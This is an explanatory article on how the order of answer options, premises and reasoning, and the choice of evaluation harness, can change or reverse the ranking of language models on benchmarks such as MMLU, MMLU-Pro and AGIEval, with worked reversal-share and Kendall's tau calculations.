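# How the order of inputs and of reasoning can reverse the ranking of AI models on a benchmark

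## What does a benchmark hold fixed, and when does a ranking reverse?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare AI models. An evaluator puts the same questions to each model, counts the correct answers and ranks the models by score on a leaderboard, which readers usually take as evidence of which model is better. But the evaluator also has to choose the order of the answer options, the wording of the instruction, whether the model should reason before it answers, and how to mark its output as right or wrong. Different reasonable choices produce different scores and sometimes change which model ranks first.

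In a well-known case from 2023, the company Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard that included MMLU, a test of four-option questions from 57 fields. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower there than in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to the code, finding that three commonly used programs each calculated the "MMLU score" differently.

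### From a question to a rank

An *item* is one benchmark question together with its correct answer. A program wraps the item in a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the program picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, and keeps doing so, the model produces a whole text. At some point the program has to extract an answer, and here the three MMLU programs parted ways:

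- The original code, from the Berkeley team behind MMLU, looked only at the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the highest.
- Stanford's HELM took the model's most probable next token, whatever it was, and gave credit only if it matched the correct letter. In Hugging Face's illustration the likeliest token is the word "Zygote". HELM marks that item wrong, while the original code can still mark it right, because the correct letter beats the other three.
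- The program of EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each letter followed by the text of its option.

After extraction the rest is arithmetic. Each item earns one or zero, the average is the model's accuracy, and sorting the accuracies gives the ranks. These are the results in percent for eight models:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI |
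|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B ranks first under two programs and Falcon-40B under the third. The prompt wording also differed slightly between programs, so the table does not isolate the effect of answer extraction. It does show that a benchmark's name alone does not specify how a score was measured.

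A benchmark's *harness* is the software, including its settings, that poses the items and turns the output into a score. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 harnesses and distinguished the benchmark, which defines what to measure (tasks, data, reference answers, metrics), from the harness, which defines how to measure it. Only 22.8% of the harnesses could quantify the uncertainty of a score, so most produce rankings without showing whether the gaps could be due to chance. For AI agents, the term also covers tools, memory handling and stopping rules. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of a set of software tasks in one agent harness and 55.4% in another.

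### The choices a benchmark leaves open

A multiple-choice benchmark fixes the questions and the correct answers and, as Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, points out, little else. An evaluator still has to settle at least the following:

- the order of the options, and whether letters or digits label them
- the wording of the instruction, including any request to reason step by step
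- how many solved examples precede the question, and in what order
- the sampling settings: whether the program always takes the most probable token or draws at random among likely ones
- the scoring rule, meaning how the program reads an answer off the output

A *configuration* is one full set of these choices. Parupudi combined six option orders with four prompt formats to make 24 configurations, then added two that score by probability instead of by generated text. All 26 resemble something that evaluators already use.

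The *input arrangement* is the order in which the options, premises, documents or images appear, provided that this order should not affect the answer. An option that reads "both A and B", for example, cannot be moved freely, because it refers to other options by their labels. The *reasoning order* is whether the model writes its reasoning before or after its answer, and the sequence in which it works through the parts of a problem.

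A school science question from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) makes both concrete. It asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and here are two of its arrangements:

| Position | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | **heat** | electrical |
| B | light | **heat** |
| C | solar | light |
| D | electrical | solar |

The question requires the same knowledge in both columns, but Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in both. It also answered A in the other two rotations of the list, so it was right once and wrong three times. In the second arrangement it put a probability of 0.56 on position A and 0.44 on the correct option, so a moderate bias towards the first position was enough to make it answer wrongly. A benchmark that used only the first arrangement would count Phi-3-mini as knowing the answer.

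The reasoning order can also vary. An *answer-first* instruction tells the model to state a letter and then explain it, while a *reasoning-first* instruction tells it to explain before stating the letter. Because a language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, the explanation can change the letter only if it comes first. With two arrangements and two reasoning orders, the radiator item has four configurations, and a typical benchmark reports the result of one.

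### Why sensitivity alone does not reverse a ranking

A new arrangement can change models' scores without changing their ranking, as when it lowers every score by ten points.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) came close to this case. They replaced words in MMLU questions with synonyms and ran 23 models on both versions. Accuracy fell by 7.72 points on average, but only two of the 253 pairs of models clearly change places in the published scores. Part of the drop is probably due to substitutions that made the questions worse. In one question, "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities". Such damage should hurt most models about equally, which would help to explain why the order mostly held.

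A change in configuration reverses a ranking only if it affects the models unequally enough. Suppose model A leads model B by *g* points, and the change lowers A's score by *a* points and B's by *b* points (a negative value means a gain). B overtakes A exactly when *a* − *b* is greater than *g*. If the difference is positive but smaller than *g*, the gap shrinks but A still leads. If it equals *g*, the models tie.

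Take two models with these scores:

| | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Model B | 76 | 74 | 75 |

In the first arrangement, A scores four points higher than B. The second arrangement lowers A's score by ten points and B's by two, so B ends up four points ahead. An evaluator who runs only the first arrangement reports that A is better, another who runs only the second reports that B is, and neither has made a mistake. Averaging the two arrangements produces a tie, which seems a fair summary if nobody has a reason to prefer one of them. But a user might care that A's score depends a good deal on the arrangement while B's barely does, and the average hides this.

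The MMLU episode fits the same inequality. Moving from HELM to EleutherAI's code lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 14.9 points and Falcon-40B's by only 4.4. The difference of 10.5 points exceeded LLaMA's lead of 6.6, so Falcon came out 3.9 points ahead. One of the two reversals in the synonym experiment involved much smaller margins. GPT-OSS-20b led GPT-4.1-mini by 81.4 to 80.7, but it lost 9.6 points while GPT-4.1-mini lost 8.3, and it finished behind by 71.8 to 72.4. The difference of 1.3 points in the losses exceeded the lead of 0.7.

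Reversals are therefore most likely among closely matched models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models on a summarization task under three prompts. The more specific prompts raised scores across the board. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under all three prompts, and most changes in rank occurred among mid-range models with nearly equal scores.

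Plant breeders faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because they test crop varieties in several locations and have to recommend one variety. *Stability Indices to Deciphering the Genotype-by-Environment Interaction (GEI) Effect* distinguishes a non-crossover interaction, where the environment changes the size of the differences between varieties, from a crossover interaction, where it changes their ranks. According to *Genetic Dissection of Phosphorus Use Efficiency and Genotype-by-Environment Interaction in Maize*, breeders can test in a few representative environments if the ranking does not change, but must test in every target environment if it does. For both crops and models, results from a single environment cannot show whether the ranking changes.

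### The reversal share

A *rank reversal*, in the strict sense, occurs when model A scores higher than model B under one configuration and lower under another. Ties and shrinking gaps do not count. This definition requires only two sets of scores and does not depend on which order is correct. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) uses the term differently, to mean that the estimated order contradicts the true one.

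With more than two configurations, it helps to know how often the order goes each way. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, introduced a simple measure for this in a study of three models on alignment-related benchmarks. Let N+ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N− the number in which B does, and N0 the number of ties. The *reversal share* is

min(N+, N−) / (N+ + N− + N0),

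the fraction of tested configurations that order the pair against the more common direction. If A leads in 18 configurations and B in 7, with 1 tie, the reversal share is 7/26, or 0.27. The tie stays in the denominator and supports neither side.

Li and colleagues prove that the share is above zero exactly when a strict reversal exists among the tested configurations. If the smaller count is at least one, then one configuration favors A and another favors B, which is a strict reversal. A share of zero still allows ties, so the verdict can vary across configurations. For example, if a model leads its rival in 20 configurations and ties it in 6, the share is zero.

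A non-zero share does not show how large the reversal is, because it counts a configuration equally whether the lead is one item or two hundred. Among Parupudi's 26 configurations, which used 3,679 items, one model took first place in a single configuration by one item, while another won 16 configurations by a median of 181.5 items. The proposition also concerns only recorded scores, so it does not establish whether a reversal would recur if the experiment were repeated.

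The reversal share also depends on the number of configurations. It can never exceed 0.5, and a small grid reaches that maximum easily. Models A and B, for example, have a share of 0.5 because each ranks higher in one of their two arrangements. A share of 0.5 from two or four configurations is much weaker evidence of an even split than 0.5 from 48.

If two evaluators pick two different configurations at random from the 26 in the 18–7–1 example, the probability that they reach opposite verdicts is 2 × 18 × 7 / (26 × 25), or about 0.39. This is higher than the share, 0.27, because either evaluator can be the one in the minority.

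Published reversal counts can mislead because they depend on the choice of baseline. Parupudi counts reversals against a reference configuration in which gemma4-12b led qwen3-14b by three items, and finds that the order reverses in 21 of 26 configurations. The reference configuration was therefore in the minority. The reversal share for the pair is at most 5/26, or 0.19, rather than 21/26, which would be impossible.

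### Kendall's tau

The reversal share follows one pair of models across many configurations. *Kendall's tau* compares two complete rankings, usually the same models under two configurations. It takes every possible pair of models, of which there are n(n − 1)/2 for n models, and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. With no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

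Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Rearranging the formula gives the share of reversed pairs, (1 − tau)/2, which is more intuitive than tau.

The eight MMLU models form 28 pairs, three of which reverse order between HELM's code and EleutherAI's. Falcon-40B ranks below LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B under HELM but above both under EleutherAI's code, and Falcon-7B likewise moves above LLaMA-7B. The other 25 pairs keep their order, so Kendall's tau is (25 − 3)/28, or 0.79.

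Tau is easy to misjudge, so it is worth converting to the share of model pairs whose order reverses. The 0.98 that Kostić and colleagues found for synonyms on MMLU corresponds to 1% of pairs. The average of 0.683 in *MÖVE* corresponds to about 16%, or about 17 of 105 pairs, so the prompts cannot have raised all 15 models' scores equally, even if the general rise was the larger effect. For Parupudi's 12 models, the rankings under the other configurations agree with the reference ranking at an average tau of 0.42, which means that a typical change of configuration reverses about 29% of the 66 pairs.

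Tau gives every pair of models the same weight, whether they are at the top or the bottom of the ranking. In the MMLU comparison, 25 of 28 pairs kept their order, but a different model ranked first.

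## Does shuffling the answer options change which model wins?

Shuffling the answer options sometimes changes which model wins, but this depends a good deal on the kind of shuffle. When researchers moved every correct answer to the same position, the rankings of older models changed a lot, and in one case the last-place model moved to first. When they shuffled the options in a large benchmark at random, only models with similar scores changed places. For the newest models, there is good evidence that the order of the options changes individual answers, but very little evidence on whether it changes the rankings.

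### How a preference for one position changes a score

A model that is uncertain of an answer may favor the first option, as Phi-3-mini did with the radiator question, or the option labeled C. Its score then depends on the position or letter of the correct answers.

Suppose that model A knows the answers to 70% of the items and picks the first option on the rest. Model B knows 75% and otherwise guesses evenly among four options. Let *p* be the share of correct answers in first place, and assume that this share also holds among the items A does not know. The expected scores are

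A = 70 + 30*p*

B = 75 + 25/4 = 81.25.

A wins when 30*p* exceeds 11.25, or when *p* is above 0.375. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the option positions, *p* is 0.25 and A scores 77.5, so B wins by 3.75 points. If the correct answer is always the first option, A scores 100.

When the correct answers are spread evenly across the four positions, A's preference for the first option doesn't lower its score, because the first option is right a quarter of the time, the same as a random guess. The preference matters only when the spread is uneven, and a random shuffle rarely makes it uneven enough on a long test. On a 100-item test, A has to guess on 30 items, and it beats B's expected score if the correct answer comes first on at least 12 of them. A random shuffle produces that about 5% of the time. On a test the size of MMLU, with 14,042 items, the chance is negligible. A position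 preference should therefore change a ranking mainly when the test is short, or when something other than chance decides where the correct answers go.

### Why a model favors a position or a letter

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. For each question, the researchers used the correct answer to look for the orders that helped and hurt the model most. On abstract algebra, GPT-4 scored 57% in the original order, 27% in the worst orders and 80% in the best, while InstructGPT scored 33%, 2% and 72%. Across the five sets, the gap between a model's best and worst scores ranged from about 13 to 75 points.

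These figures are limits on how much option order could change a score, because no ordinary test chooses a separate order for each question and each model. InstructGPT's best score on algebra is higher than GPT-4's original one, but the two models saw the options in different orders. The experiment therefore shows that order changes scores, but it doesn't show that order reverses the ranking.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its two or three leading options, and that their positions then determine its choice. One of their example questions asks what most items in shops are even during a sale, and the options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on over 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, which suggests that the questions themselves are partly responsible. Placing the two leading options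 first and last strengthened the effect, and placing them next to each other weakened it.

Larger experiments fit the conjecture. An item *flips* if a model's answer to it changes at least once across the arrangements tested, and the *flip rate* is the share of items that flip. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* found that flips were concentrated on items where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. More accurate models also had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). Whether the uncertainty causes the flips remains untested.

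A model that picks the second option too often may be biased toward its position or its letter. An ordinary list can't distinguish the two, because the second option is always B. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate them with 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They first shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. They then removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the answer labels barely changed when they shuffled the letters (from 5.5 to 5.1 points), but fell to 1.0 when they removed them. They concluded that letters were a main cause of the bias. Telling the model that the options were in random order did not reduce it.

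In the same experiments, though, llama-30B and falcon-40B remained clearly biased without any letters, so letters don't explain all of the bias. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, replaced the letters with rare symbols and found that the bias changed unpredictably, whether they shuffled the symbols or the options. The distinction between letter and position often makes no difference for rankings, because most shuffling experiments keep the list labeled A to D and move the text, so an option that moves gets a new position and a new letter at once.

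### Moving every correct answer to the same position

Zheng and colleagues also ran the harshest version of the test. They put all the correct answers in MMLU at A, then all at B, and so on. Accuracies are in percent, with the highest in each column in bold:

| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | **67.2** | 65.3 | 68.5 | **74.2** | 60.9 |
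| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | **68.6** | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
| llama-30B | 53.1 | **68.2** | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | **69.1** |

A different model wins at each placement of the correct answers. Llama-30B is first when they are at A and last when they are at D, while falcon-inst-40B goes from last to first. These reversals are strict, and most are by wide margins, though the lead at B is only 0.1 points. They also match which letters the models choose when the correct answers are evenly spread. On 1,000 such questions, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, and gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often.

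Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 11 models and got a more extreme result. In the original order, Llama2-7b came last with 41.8%, almost 32 points behind the leader, Yi-34b. When every correct answer was at A, it came first with 66.4%, 0.2 points ahead of Yi-34b. Placing the correct answers at A reversed the ranking of 15 of the 55 pairs of models. Placing them at B or at C reversed 13 each, and placing them at D reversed four.

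Averaging the four placements removes almost all of this effect. In the table above, the six models keep their original order when ranked by their averages, and gpt-3.5-turbo's average equals its original score. In the data from Alzahrani and colleagues, only one of the 55 pairs of models changes order, and the two models in that pair finish within 0.2 points of each other. Both results are consistent with the example of models A and B. Fixed placements are therefore a good test of whether a model has a preference, but a poor guide to how shuffling would affect a leaderboard whose correct answers are already well spread across the options.

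### Shuffling at random

Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled options at random, once on a small set of questions and once on the whole of MMLU.

The small set had 300 questions from three subjects, edited by hand so that no option referred to another. Yi-6b lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth, while Llama2-13b-chat gained 6.0 points and moved up several places. The top two models kept their positions. Kendall's tau was 0.564, and 12 of the 55 pairs reversed. (The paper describes its tau as rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but the printed value matches ordinary tau for the published scores.) With 300 questions, the standard error of a score near 40% is almost three points, so many of these swaps could easily go the other way on another 300 questions.

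On all of MMLU, the same kind of shuffle reversed only three of the 55 pairs, for a tau of about 0.89. The models in each of those three pairs had scored within 1.4 points of each other before the shuffle, and one pair, Yi-6b and Llama2-70b-chat, had been 0.01 points apart.

All 11 models lost accuracy when the full benchmark was shuffled, by between 1.3 and 9.7 points, although a preference for some position should help about as often as it hurts. Part of the loss may come from options that cannot be moved freely, such as "both A and B". Another possible cause is that the models saw MMLU in its original order during training. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models also scored highest in the original order on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten options per question. If one model has memorized the published order and its rival has not, a shuffle could reverse their ranking even if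 neither favors any position.

Random shuffling did not change the ranking in two other studies from 2025. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* shuffled the options in six medical datasets, and the average scores of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-7B changed by less than one point. The two models were almost 20 points apart, so shuffling was unlikely to reverse their order.

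*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o stayed ahead of the smaller GPT-4o mini on MMLU and on a set of medical questions when the answer options were shuffled. The paper measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. On MMLU without solved examples in the prompt, shuffling left GPT-4o at 0.83 and lowered GPT-4o mini from 0.76 to 0.73, so the gap widened. With solved examples, shuffling narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.08.

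The ranking did reverse on a different task in the same study. Each model read two answers to a question and had to choose the one a human judge would prefer, or answer that neither was better. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini led by 0.55 to 0.54 in the original order and trailed by 0.48 to 0.52 after Guan and colleagues shuffled the answers. However, its initial lead was only 0.01, on 1,958 comparisons.

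### What the ranges in SCORE can and cannot establish

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models on several versions of the same benchmarks. It arranged the answer options in ten orders for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and in four orders for AGIEval, which has 2,340 questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT. Each ordering put all the correct answers in one position. The prompt stayed the same, and the models wrote out a response that ended with the letter of their chosen option.

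The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. Consistency is the percentage of pairs of answers to the same question that match, right or wrong.

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Consistency | AGIEval accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 73.1 (70.5–75.3) | 83.1 | 76.5 (75.3–77.3) | 88.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.0 (63.7–69.9) | 76.6 | 73.6 (72.1–74.7) | 82.5 |
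| Mistral Large 123B | 66.4 (65.0–69.1) | 79.1 | 68.2 (66.8–68.8) | 78.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 64.0 (59.2–68.7) | 76.2 | 71.7 (70.2–73.6) | 80.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 57.5 (52.2–62.0) | 76.1 | 70.3 (69.1–72.4) | 84.1 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 52.0 (49.2–55.6) | 61.6 | 68.1 (65.0–71.1) | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.2 (41.1–51.6) | 59.6 | 56.2 (53.8–58.8) | 67.2 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 44.4 (38.5–52.2) | 65.9 | 55.6 (52.6–60.2) | 72.3 |
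| Mistral Nemo 12B | 40.8 (34.0–46.6) | 58.6 | 51.6 (35.9–65.1) | 61.2 |

Nalbandyan and colleagues illustrate the effect with Llama-3.1 405B and Llama-3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro. They report that the two models can score 70.5 and 69.5 with one order of the options, or 75 and 63 with another. The gap changes from 1 point to 12, but the larger model leads both times.

It is also unclear whether the gap ever changed by that much. The paper does not state that the two scores in each comparison come from the same ordering, and they seem to come from the ends of the two ranges, with one model's lowest score set beside nearly the other's highest, and then the reverse. The ranges alone show only that the gap in any shared ordering is between 0.6 and 11.6 points. The two models never swap places, because the larger model's lowest score is higher than the smaller model's highest. Llama-3.1 405B came first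 in all ten orderings of MMLU-Pro and all four of AGIEval.

Lower down the table, some reversals must have happened. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 70B scored between 63.7 and 69.9 depending on the order of the options, while Mistral Large scored between 65.0 and 69.1. Mistral was therefore ahead in the ordering where Llama scored lowest and behind in the ordering where Llama scored highest. Two models must change places at least once whenever one's range lies strictly inside the other's.

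Applying this reasoning to all 36 pairs gives the following counts:

| | Must reverse | Cannot reverse | Ranges leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| AGIEval | 4 | 26 | 6 |

Two of the four reversals on AGIEval involve Mistral Nemo, whose scores spread over 29 points. Some of that spread may have little to do with order, since its score also varied by 8.4 points between five runs with random sampling and a fixed order. SCORE's test is also harsher than an ordinary shuffle, because each ordering puts all the correct answers in the same position. Most pairs still could not reverse, and the winner never changed, which is fairly reassuring about rankings of models that are far apart.

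### Newer models

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six current language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,700 difficult questions. Each question was presented with its answer options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. The models' accuracies ranged from about 56% to 72%, and no model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 percentage points across the eight orders.

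The individual answers were much less stable. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed 170 answers: 56 from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right, and 52 from one wrong answer to another. This was a net gain of six correct answers. GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620 answers for a net gain of 26. Some answers would presumably have changed even if the order had stayed the same, because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Each option kept its label when it moved, so the experiment could not detect a preference for a particular label.

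If neither model's score varies by more than 2.6 points, the gap between them cannot change by more than 5.2 points, so models further apart than that kept their order in all eight presentations. Closer pairs may have swapped places, but we cannot tell from the ranges alone.

Law school admission questions gave a similar result. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), eight models answered 1,037 questions with the options in their original order and again after the options were shuffled. Frontier models changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers and small models between 25% and 30%, with no systematic effect on accuracy. The paper attributes the small models' changes to randomness rather than position because they lost and gained correct answers about equally. This doesn't rule out a position effect, since a model with a strong position preference would also lose and gain about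 equally if the correct answers were evenly spread across positions before and after the shuffle.

Forcing the correct answer into one position still affects the scores of some large models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested this on MMLU and reports the spread between each model's scores at its best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, without solved examples, the spread was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested. Larger models generally had smaller spreads, but Qwen3-235B's was 12.1 points and the far smaller Qwen3-8B's was 6.6. On a Chinese version of the test, GPT-5.2's spread was 20.8 points, even with an instruction to think step by step. The paper doesn't report rankings, so it doesn't show whether these shifts change which model wins, but an 8-point spread is larger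 than many of the gaps between neighboring models on a leaderboard.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tamba with four commercial models, in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model makes so few mistakes that position bias hardly affects its score. But the differences between models are also tiny there, so a small change can still alter the ranking. On the 77 questions of an official LSAT, shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score from 98.7% to 97.4%, a difference of one question, and it lost first place to a model it had tied with.

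## Does the order of premises, documents or images change which model wins?

Input order can change which model wins, but few experiments test this directly. Most studies measure how often a model changes its answer when the order of its input changes, and don't report how the models rank in each order. The clearest reversals came from moving the image from the start of the prompt to the end. Randomly shuffling premises or documents changes many answers, but there is little evidence that it changes which model wins.

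### Premises in the order of use

The order of the premises in a logic or math problem usually doesn't change the correct answer, but Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that it affects how accurately language models solve the problem. They asked models to derive conclusions from facts and if-then rules. The models did best when the rules appeared in the order the proof uses them, and other orders lowered accuracy by over 30% in some cases. Accuracy also fell on school math problems when the researchers rearranged the sentences. They concluded that models work best when facts appear in the order the reasoning needs them.

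Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, tested the same idea by trying to make problems easier. They chose math problems that present information in a different order from the one the solution uses. GPT-4o then rewrote each problem twice, once with the information in solution order and once in reverse. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 attempted each version up to 15 times. Solution order generally raised the share of problems a model solved, though the gains for DeepSeek-R1 were sometimes marginal. Reverse order usually lowered accuracy, but by less than solution order raised it, and in two cases accuracy rose slightly.

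This experiment provides little evidence about rankings, because Zhou and colleagues mostly gave harder problems to stronger models. To see whether some models depend on order more than others, they wrote nonsense problems that resemble math but have no answer, using nouns such as "plumbus" from *Rick and Morty*. Twelve models each responded to 300 of these problems. The researchers then measured how much the order in which a model mentioned the nouns differed from their order in the problem, with zero meaning no difference. Mixtral-8x7B scored lowest, at 0.425, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 scored highest, at 0.788.

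These scores correlated at −0.87 with the models' coding ranks on LMArena, a public leaderboard, and at −0.85 with their math ranks. Rank 1 is the best, so the negative correlations mean that stronger models followed the order of the problem less closely.

The measure is flawed, though, because it can count repetition as reordering. It counts the edits needed to turn one list of nouns into the other and divides by the length of the longer list. If a model mentions three nouns in their original order but mentions each one twice, three of the six entries in its list are insertions, so it scores 0.5 without having reordered anything. That is close to GPT-3.5-turbo's average of 0.502. Dividing by length corrects for longer answers, as Zhou and colleagues argue, but only partly. Reasoning models write long answers in which the same nouns recur, so some of the correlation may reflect length. Claude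 3.7 Sonnet is also a clear exception to the correlation, with the third-best coding rank of the twelve models but only the eighth-highest flexibility score.

Asking a model to put the conditions in order before solving the problem raised Llama-3.1-8b's accuracy on both sets of problems in the test but lowered Mixtral's on both. An evaluator therefore can't count on a standard instruction to remove the effect of order equally for every model.

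### Reshuffling premises that are already in random order

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) used a much simpler task. Each problem states who is directly in front of whom in a line of people, then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. There were 200 problems for each of nine line lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people.

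Every problem also had a second version with the same answer, in which the researchers reshuffled the premises and changed some of them from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". To separate the two changes, they tested a version with only the reshuffle, which changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewording all the premises this way lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

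The 1.4-point difference is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings because the two experiments make different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared the order of the proof with other orders. Jiang and Zhai had already shuffled the premises in their original version, so the reshuffle replaced one random order with another. Helpful orders are as likely in one version as in the other, so a model should have about the same average accuracy on both, even if it depends heavily on order. The result shows that a random reshuffle hardly changes a score on a test of this size, but order could still matter on individual problems.

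As with answer options, if a benchmark already presents its premises in random order, reshuffling them should reverse the ranking only of models with very close scores. Among the four GPT models in this experiment, only GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were that close on the front/behind problems.

Rewriting the premises changed the ranking more. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the highest in each column in bold. The left/right columns show accuracy on the same problems with "left of" and "right of" in place of "in front of" and "behind".

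| Model | Front/behind, original | Front/behind, rewritten | Left/right, original | Left/right, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | **94.1** | 87.1 | 80.4 | **90.0** |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | **89.8** | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | **86.2** | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 64.2 | 66.1 |

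Three models each come first in at least one of the four columns. GPT-5's one-point lead in the first column could easily be due to chance, but the changes on left/right are too large for that. Qwen3.5-27B leads GPT-5 by 5.8 points on the original problems and trails it by 6.7 on the rewritten ones. But the rewritten versions differ in wording as well as order, and the small effect of the reshuffle suggests that the wording is mainly responsible. GPT-4.1, for example, answered yes to 78% of the original left/right questions, although the correct answer was no for half of them.

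GPT-5-mini gained only two points on front/behind after the rewrite, but its answers changed from right to wrong on 278 problems and from wrong to right on 314.

The models in the table used little or no reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4, which Jiang and Zhai tested separately, scored 99.9% on the original front/behind problems and 99.4% on the rewritten ones when set to reason at length. Scores that high leave hardly any room for the ranking to reverse. The gap was wider for lines of 2,048 people, where the same model scored 94.0% on the original problems and 65.0% on the rewritten ones, although the longer problems also presented the premises differently from the shorter ones.

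### Rewording theorems

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) reports that which of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o does better depends on how a theorem is reworded. The study took 50 theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics, reworded each in up to eight ways, and asked the models to judge whether each statement was true. When the rewording swapped the two sides of a comparison, so that "√x ≥ 0" became "0 ≤ √x", Claude Sonnet got 16.7% wrong and GPT-4o got none wrong. When it replaced a term such as "prime" with its definition, Claude Sonnet got 6.0% wrong and GPT-4o got 10.0% wrong.

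The percentages are consistent with a set of 12 comparisons and 50 definitions. If those are the sizes, the reversal means that one model first made two errors to the other's none, then three to the other's five. These are far too few errors to rank the two models. On a larger set of 103 theorems, Claude Sonnet's error rate on swapped comparisons was only 8.3%.

One of Claude Sonnet's errors is also debatable. It denied that the square root of every real number is at least zero. The claim is true in the library, which defines the square root of a negative number as zero, but in ordinary mathematics a negative number has no real square root. Claude Sonnet accepted the same claim in its original form, so its answers were inconsistent under either convention.

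With all nine models and 103 theorems, Kendall's tau between the model rankings for any two kinds of rewording ranged from 0.00, where about half the pairs of models reverse, to 0.91. But the lowest values involved the two smallest groups, which had 24 and 26 items, and Thomas and Thomas caution against reading much into those values.

The evidence that models differ in stability is stronger. Of the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged at least one rewording for 41.9%, compared with 4.7% for DeepSeek V3. On the larger set, the figures were 41.7% and 9.5%. The models in between were too close to separate.

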